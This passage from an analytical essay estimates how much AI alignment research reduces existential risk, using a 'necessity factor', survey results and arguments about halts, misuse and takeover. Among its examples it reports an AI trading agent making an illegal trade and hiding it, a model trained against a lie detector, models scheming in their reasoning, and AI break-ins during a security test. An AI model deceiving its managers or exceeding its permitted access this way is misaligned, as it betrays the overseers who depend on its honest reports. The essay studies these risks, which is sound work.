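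Forethought presents these as rough estimates. They don't rule out working on early deadlines, but someone who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good, before allowing for how likely each date is. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately would have that much more effect in the 2027 scenario. It advises funders to favor later deadlines, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two and could pay for much more research over ten.

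## Whether existential success depends on the research

Most of the microdoom figures so far use an invented necessity factor of 0.2. If the true factor is 0.02 or 0.8, those figures change in proportion. The factor depends on how likely people are to survive with and without a solution to alignment.

### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

"Survival depends on solving alignment" can mean that nobody survives without a solution, that a solution guarantees survival, or only that a solution raises the chance of existential success.

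In the running example, the chance of existential success is 0.9 with a solution and 0.7 without one. A solution is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success, but it still raises the chance by 0.2, or 200,000 microdooms. If it were both necessary and sufficient, the chances would be 1 and 0, and a solution would be worth five times as much.

The overall probabilities of AI catastrophe that people often quote can't stand in for the necessity factor. Transformer reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. In an invented example, three people all put the chance of existential catastrophe at 25%, but for different reasons.

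| Chance that alignment is solved in time | Success if solved | Success if not | Overall risk | Necessity factor | Most that further research could remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 25% | 1.0 | 25 points |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.65 | 25% | 0.2 | 10 points |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.0 | 0 points |

The overall risk limits the last column, since solving alignment can't remove more risk than there is. But the value of a whole solution can exceed the overall risk. In the first row, for example, the risk is only 25% because a solution will probably arrive.

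The comparison also has to hold everything else fixed. Researchers are more likely to solve alignment if the problem is easy and developers are careful, and people would be safer in those circumstances anyway. Someone who subtracts the chance of survival in worlds without a solution from the chance in worlds with one will credit the solution with some of the effect of an easy problem and careful developers.

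### Whether present methods are enough

A low necessity factor is easiest to defend if AI systems turn out to be aligned without much special effort. In 2020, John Wentworth gave this about a 10% chance in *Alignment By Default*, but some researchers now think it is likely.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that the tools people already have will probably be enough to align AI. Under the older theory, training an AI hard on an imperfect measure of success would give it goals nobody wanted. Garriga-Alonso instead sees models getting better at following their developers' intentions as training increases. He discusses an experiment in which an AI trading agent, under pressure from its managers, made an illegal trade and covered it up. The agent almost never did this when the instructions clearly discouraged it, so he thinks it had been guessing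 what its managers wanted. In another experiment, researchers trained a model against a simple lie detector that read its internal activity. The model's rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%, and the detector kept working throughout.

He also answers the objection that today's models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He says that models this weak can't hide their plans either, and that nobody has caught one scheming to take over the world in its written reasoning. He expects each aligned model to help people align the next.

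Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment research, but he still thinks survival depends partly on the research. In the discussion of his essay, he said things would be in terrible shape if everyone in the field quit, and that current levels of investment seemed to be working. Someone who agrees with him could give past research a great deal of credit and still advise a newcomer to do something else.

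David Dalrymple's change of mind was larger. Until 2026 he directed a British government programme on getting useful work out of untrusted AI systems by requiring them to prove that their output is safe. In January 2026, according to Transformer, he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. In a dialogue with Vals, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he explains that language models absorb human literature before developers train them to pursue goals. He thinks this starts them close enough to good values that further reflection and training will bring them closer still. He thinks people could still build a cold, amoral optimiser by training a system from scratch without human literature, like the game-playing AlphaZero.

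Dalrymple estimated a 5–8% risk of extinction assuming no further progress in alignment, so by his estimate more alignment research could reduce the risk by at most 50,000 to 80,000 microdooms. In the first worked example, solving the remaining 90% of the problem would reduce it by 180,000. Dalrymple still calls a 5–8% risk unacceptable.

By July 2026 he was below 5%, and much of what remained wasn't a failure of alignment. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* lists five sources of risk from an interview with him:

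- he is wrong about AI systems' tendency to become good
- solar farms compete with food crops for land
- somebody uses AI to make a biological weapon
- a country launches a first strike with an unproven weapon
- two strong but violent coalitions go to war.

If we assume, for illustration, that the five were equally likely, the first would account for about one percentage point, or 10,000 microdooms.

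But other people can't simply adopt his figure. Dalrymple thinks biological humans will inevitably lose power over time, and that this isn't necessarily bad. He even thinks lasting human control of the future should be avoided. Someone who shares all his predictions but counts a permanent loss of human control as an existential catastrophe should put the risk far above 5%. His main evidence is also hard to check, because it comes from his own conversations with successive models, and he says he can't pass it on.

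Critics of both men point out that the hardest test, supervising systems more capable than people, is still to come. Garriga-Alonso's argument about written reasoning is weaker once models can plan without writing their plans down. Some commenters also expect a different kind of AI to replace language models, in which case a good start from human text may not carry over to it. Michael Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, doesn't see how the risk of extinction could be below 25% on the present course. If researchers solve the problem in time, he thinks it will be through luck, because society isn't taking it seriously enough.

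Carelessness could cause alignment to fail even if it is easy. One off-the-cuff estimate puts the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 10%, assuming that alignment is easy and that the methods carry over to more powerful systems.

Language models have behaved well so far, which is a reason to put the chance of success without further research higher than people did in 2020. But this evidence comes almost entirely from systems that couldn't have taken over if they had tried, so it can't justify much confidence in any particular number. Garriga-Alonso asked people to keep watching for signs of trouble. The break-ins of July 2026 look like one, though breaking into computers during a cybersecurity test falls far short of planning to seize control.

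### Whether a halt could replace a solution

People could also survive by never building the dangerous systems. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways for humanity to survive AI:

- scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful
- humanity bans the research that would make it so
- extremely powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity
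- people reliably detect and disable any system that does have such goals.

Any one of these four routes is enough for survival. Alignment is the third, and in this model the necessity factor is the probability that the other three all fail. If each of those has a 30% chance of working when the others haven't (an invented figure), the factor is 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.34. Even with the same probabilities, the factor depends on which research counts as alignment. If the field's research also supplies the tools for detecting and disabling dangerous systems, a solution covers two of the four routes, and the factor becomes the chance that the remaining two fail, which is 0.7<sup>2</sup>, or 0.49.

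Rory Svarc objects that the paper doesn't establish that extremely powerful AI would enter a destructive conflict with humanity. The paper gives scarce resources and people's plans to control AI as reasons to expect conflict. If AI that escaped all four safeguards had only an even chance of destroying humanity, the factor of 0.34 would fall to 0.17.

A ban is the route that depends least on science, but it would have to hold for what Cappelen and his co-authors envisage as thousands of years. Governments might allow today's systems and forbid anything more powerful, though the line would be hard to draw. They might ban all machine learning, or even outlaw programming languages. They could enforce the ban through treaties like those against chemical weapons, or a taboo might develop like the one against human cloning. People would have to agree that AI threatens their existence before companies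 and countries would give up large benefits and trust their rivals to do the same. Cappelen and his colleagues suggest that anyone who favours this route should prepare to use AI accidents to win support for a ban.

Dalrymple thinks an agreement for everyone to slow down is no longer realistic, citing China's drive to make its own advanced chips. But he thinks the United States and China could agree on measures to limit misuse, such as keeping the most capable models behind filters instead of releasing them for anyone to run.

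A permanent halt reduces the value of alignment research because it makes success more likely even without a solution. Suppose that without a solution, the chance of success is 0.9 if people halt AI for good and 0.6 if they don't. If the chance of a halt is one in three, the overall chance of success without a solution is 0.7, as in the running example. If the chance of a halt is two in three, the chance of success rises to 0.8 and the necessity factor falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

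Many supporters of a halt want a pause of years or decades to give researchers time. Such a pause makes research *more* valuable, because it raises the chance that the work finishes before anyone needs it. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate, reported by Transformer, also depends on both politics and research. He thinks the risk from misalignment could fall to 7% if countries had the will to coordinate and invested heavily in safety.

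Existential success requires keeping a good long-term future possible. Unlike a solution, a permanent ban might rule out much of that future if it meant outlawing programming for thousands of years.

### What a solution would leave undone

Aligned AI does what people intend, so it can still cause harm when people intend harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists misalignment as one of three groups of risks. The other two are misuse, which includes biological attacks, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, and systemic risks, which include the concentration of power and the lock-in of one set of values.

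How much misuse a solution to alignment prevents depends on whose wishes the AI follows. A system aligned with its user would help a terrorist design a pathogen, while one aligned with the interests of humanity would refuse. Much of the work on current systems is closer to the first kind of alignment. It aims for an AI that carries out its user's tasks well and doesn't acquire catastrophic goals of its own.

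A solution could make concentrated power more likely. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. A ruler whose army and civil service consisted of reliably obedient AI would not face that risk. In the invented example, suppose the 30% chance of failure without a solution consists of 24 percentage points from misaligned AI and 6 from everything else. A solution removes the 24 points, but the 6 grow to 10 because whoever controls the AI can now depend on it. The chance of success rises from 0.7 to 0.9, so the necessity factor is 0.20 rather than 0.24.

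Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone intending harm. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as humanity slowly losing control of large systems it depends on, such as politics, the economy and culture. If companies replaced their staff with AI one job at a time, and governments came to depend on AI firms instead of workers for revenue, most people would lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed, and might never get it back. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

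Garriga-Alonso's list of problems to work on next includes gradual disempowerment, bioterrorism and the danger that one person gains permanent power over everyone else. So even someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved doesn't regard solving it as sufficient for existential success.

Leaders in the field have shifted towards risks other than misalignment. In February 2026 the organisers of a private meeting on existential risk surveyed the attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. Of those 59, 43 said the field should direct more effort to the risk of takeover by people using AI. They leaned slightly towards less effort on takeover by misaligned AI, with an average of −0.14 on a scale from −2 to 2. Memos from the meeting suggested that the risks from aligned AI could be as important as alignment itself.

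That is weaker evidence about the size of these risks than it looks. One critic pointed out that the organisers had invited people who tended to think alike, and that widely read memos at the meeting had argued for this priority. The question was also about *extra* effort, so someone could think misalignment is the larger danger and still want the next researcher to work on whichever problem has fewer people working on it.

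### A survey that asked the question directly

Surveys usually ask how likely a catastrophe is. Rob Bensinger's *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021) comes closer to asking how much depends on the research. In May 2021 Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contacted about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be drastically less than it could have been

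1. because humanity didn't do enough technical AI safety research
2. because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

For the first question, respondents were to compare the actual future with the future of an otherwise identical world that made a huge research effort. Bensinger suggested imagining ten thousand top researchers working for 200 years before human-level AI arrives. That is 2 million person-years, 200 times Dearnaley's central estimate of all the work so far.

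The median of 20% matches the invented necessity factor, but it measures something smaller. Respondents compared the huge effort with what they *expected* to happen, which might already include a solution. If the huge effort is certain to succeed,

answer to question 1 = (1 − chance of a solution anyway) × necessity factor.

Someone who answers 20% must believe in a necessity factor of 0.4 if they think researchers have an even chance of solving alignment anyway, or 0.25 if they think the chance is one in five. Bensinger didn't ask respondents for that chance, so nobody can calculate the factor from the published medians. His wording also covers more than existential catastrophe. One respondent noted that a future could be far better than the present and still drastically worse than it might have been.

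The respondents' comments explain why many gave different answers to the two questions. One person put the risk from too little research at 20% and the risk from AI not doing what its deployers wanted at 90%, because the research was "necessary but not sufficient". Another, who gave 26% and 66%, thought researchers might solve alignment but the company building the AI might apply the solution badly or ignore it. Safe AI might also always be less capable, so that competition would drive it out, or alignment might be impossible. A few people gave a higher number for the first question, one of them because a massive research effort might also prevent other disasters, such as failures of coordination between countries.

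One respondent questioned whether the imagined world could be otherwise identical. A civilisation willing to hold back AI for such a project would already be willing to sacrifice speed for safety, and that willingness alone might remove most of the risk.

These answers came from a small group who chose to reply, and many of them called their own numbers unstable. Among those who left comments, answers to the first question ranged from 1.9% to 98%. Bensinger, who knew the field well, had predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim close to his first question, but only 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of those organisations (58%) did.

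More recent surveys are less useful for estimating the necessity factor. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that 78% of the AI experts surveyed thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which doesn't measure how much success depends on their research. The median estimate from the 2026 meeting was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. This is an overall risk, and as the table of three people showed, it is compatible with a necessity factor of 0 or 1. The best direct evidence on the factor therefore predates ChatGPT and the developments that changed Dalrymple's mind.

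### When safety research does harm

Critics of the 2026 career estimate pointed out that safety research can do harm by making AI easier to sell, which speeds up its development. It can also lead people to think a system is safer than it is. Suppose a new test helps developers cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 8% for each system they release, but makes them confident enough to release two systems instead of one. The total risk rises from 10% to about 15%.

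The share-based formula can't account for this kind of harm, and can even give a programme more credit for causing it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that researchers solve alignment in time. With the running example's figures, the overall chance of success is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. A research programme then raises the chance of a solution to 35%, but also makes developers overconfident, which lowers the chance of success without a solution from 0.70 to 0.68. The overall chance is now 0.68 + 0.35 × 0.22 = 0.757. The programme has added 3,000 microdooms, but the formula counts it as averting 10,000 (the extra five percentage points multiplied by the necessity factor of 0.2). Using the new factor of 0.22 would raise that figure to 11,000, because the programme has made the world more dependent on a solution.

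Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, go further and argue that safety measures may be harmful in general. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would improve her grip. The chalk will let her climb higher but won't stop her falling, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a fatal accident. For AI, the argument has four premises:

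1. A safety failure is certain to happen, where a failure means something like an event that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. The paper presents this seemingly sound argument for an implausible conclusion as a puzzle and invites readers to find the false premise.

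The first premise looks the most doubtful. A constant yearly risk makes failure almost certain in the end, but a risk that shrinks fast enough does not. If the risk is 1% this year and halves every year after that, the total over all future years is less than 2%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people, rules and devices, which limits how reliable it can become. They add that safety needs precision while destruction doesn't, and compare staying safe to hitting an ever smaller bullseye. Even if AI increases safety and danger equally fast, they expect the balance to fluctuate, with brief lapses becoming more destructive as AI grows more powerful. These are reasons to expect that near-perfect safety will be hard, but they don't show that it is impossible, especially if aligned AI systems can take over some of the work that fallible people do now.

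Another weakness of the argument is that only the first failure counts toward the outcome. A fall from four feet ends the climb, but a small AI disaster might not end AI development. The authors discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but saving it is obviously still right. They answer that AI catastrophe, unlike the later attacks, isn't certain, and that an early disaster might lead people to prevent a later one.

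The effect of safety research on humanity's survival depends on whether an early disaster is more likely to stop AI development than the research is to succeed. Suppose that without the research, an early, survivable disaster is certain and has a 10% chance of ending development for good. Otherwise, development continues until AI kills everyone. With the research, there is a 30% chance that AI never fails and a 70% chance that the first failure is fatal. Humanity's chance of survival is then 10% without the research and 30% with it. The argument that the research lowers this chance assumes that the 30% is zero. But the 10% is just as uncertain as the 30%, because nobody has seen how governments would react to an AI disaster that killed 10,000 people.

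For existential risk, the second premise also stops holding once AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, because a later failure can't kill more people than that. Cappelen and colleagues accept in a footnote that if there is a maximum level of damage, the argument works only until failure might be fatal. After that point, delay only gives people more years of life.

Readers on the forum LessWrong mostly criticized the argument. One asked whether the paper assumes its conclusion, and another said it overlooks that the main safety measure many people want is a halt. The argument doesn't apply to a halt, because a halt would stop AI development. The paper does mention bans on some AI research as a possible consequence of its view. A third reader thought the point was excellent and that his own alignment proposals were vulnerable to it. He seems right that the argument applies to some research,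 namely work that prevents small, visible failures while leaving large ones possible.

### When progress and necessity go together

The contribution share and the necessity factor both depend on how hard alignment is, although the calculation so far has multiplied them as if they were independent. If alignment is easy, each year of research solves a large share of the problem, but people would probably have survived without a solution. If it is hard, each year solves very little, and survival depends far more on a solution.

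Suppose there are two possible worlds, each with a probability of one half (all the numbers are invented).

| | Easy world | Hard world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a solution from one person-year | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.0000505 |
| Necessity factor | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.41 |
| Value of the person-year in microdooms | 2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The expected value of a person-year is 1.4 microdooms, the average of 2 and 0.8. Multiplying the average share by the average necessity factor instead gives 0.0000505 × 0.41, or about 21 microdooms, which is nearly 15 times the correct value. This is the same mistake as in finm's puzzle-box example, because the large share comes from the easy world and the large necessity factor from the hard one.

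In general, the expected value of a product is

E[share × factor] = E[share] × E[factor] + Cov(share, factor),

where E means the expected value and Cov is the covariance, which is negative when one quantity tends to be high while the other is low. Here it comes to −19.3 microdooms, which turns 20.7 into 1.4.

The error is largest for people who are most unsure which world they live in.

| Chance of the easy world | True expected value | Product of the averages |
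|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 microdooms | 7.9 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 21 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 8.8 |

In this example, the true value always lies between 0.8 and 2, so it hardly matters how likely the easy world is. The product of the averages can be more than ten times the true value.

The share and the factor can also rise and fall together, in which case multiplying their averages gives too low an estimate. Suppose there is an even chance that AI progress stalls. If it does, researchers never get dangerous systems to study and nobody needs a solution, so the share and the factor are both zero. If it doesn't, a person-year contributes 0.00002 of a solution and the factor is 0.4. The true expected value is 4 microdooms, while the product of the averages is only 2.

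Anyone using the formula can avoid this mistake by estimating both quantities for each world, multiplying the two within that world, and then averaging the results. The mistake is harder to avoid when the numbers come from different people. Dearnaley's 10%, for instance, is one person's view of how much researchers have solved, while Bensinger's medians combine the views of 44 others. Multiplying an optimist's estimate of progress by a pessimist's estimate of necessity gives a figure that neither would accept.

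At 0.0001 of a solution per person-year, the easy world needs 10,000 person-years of research, which is Dearnaley's central estimate of what the field has already done. If we are in that world, existing methods are enough, as Garriga-Alonso believes, and another year of research adds nothing. The next person-year then has value only in the hard world. If the two worlds are still equally likely, it is worth half of 0.8 microdooms, or 0.4.
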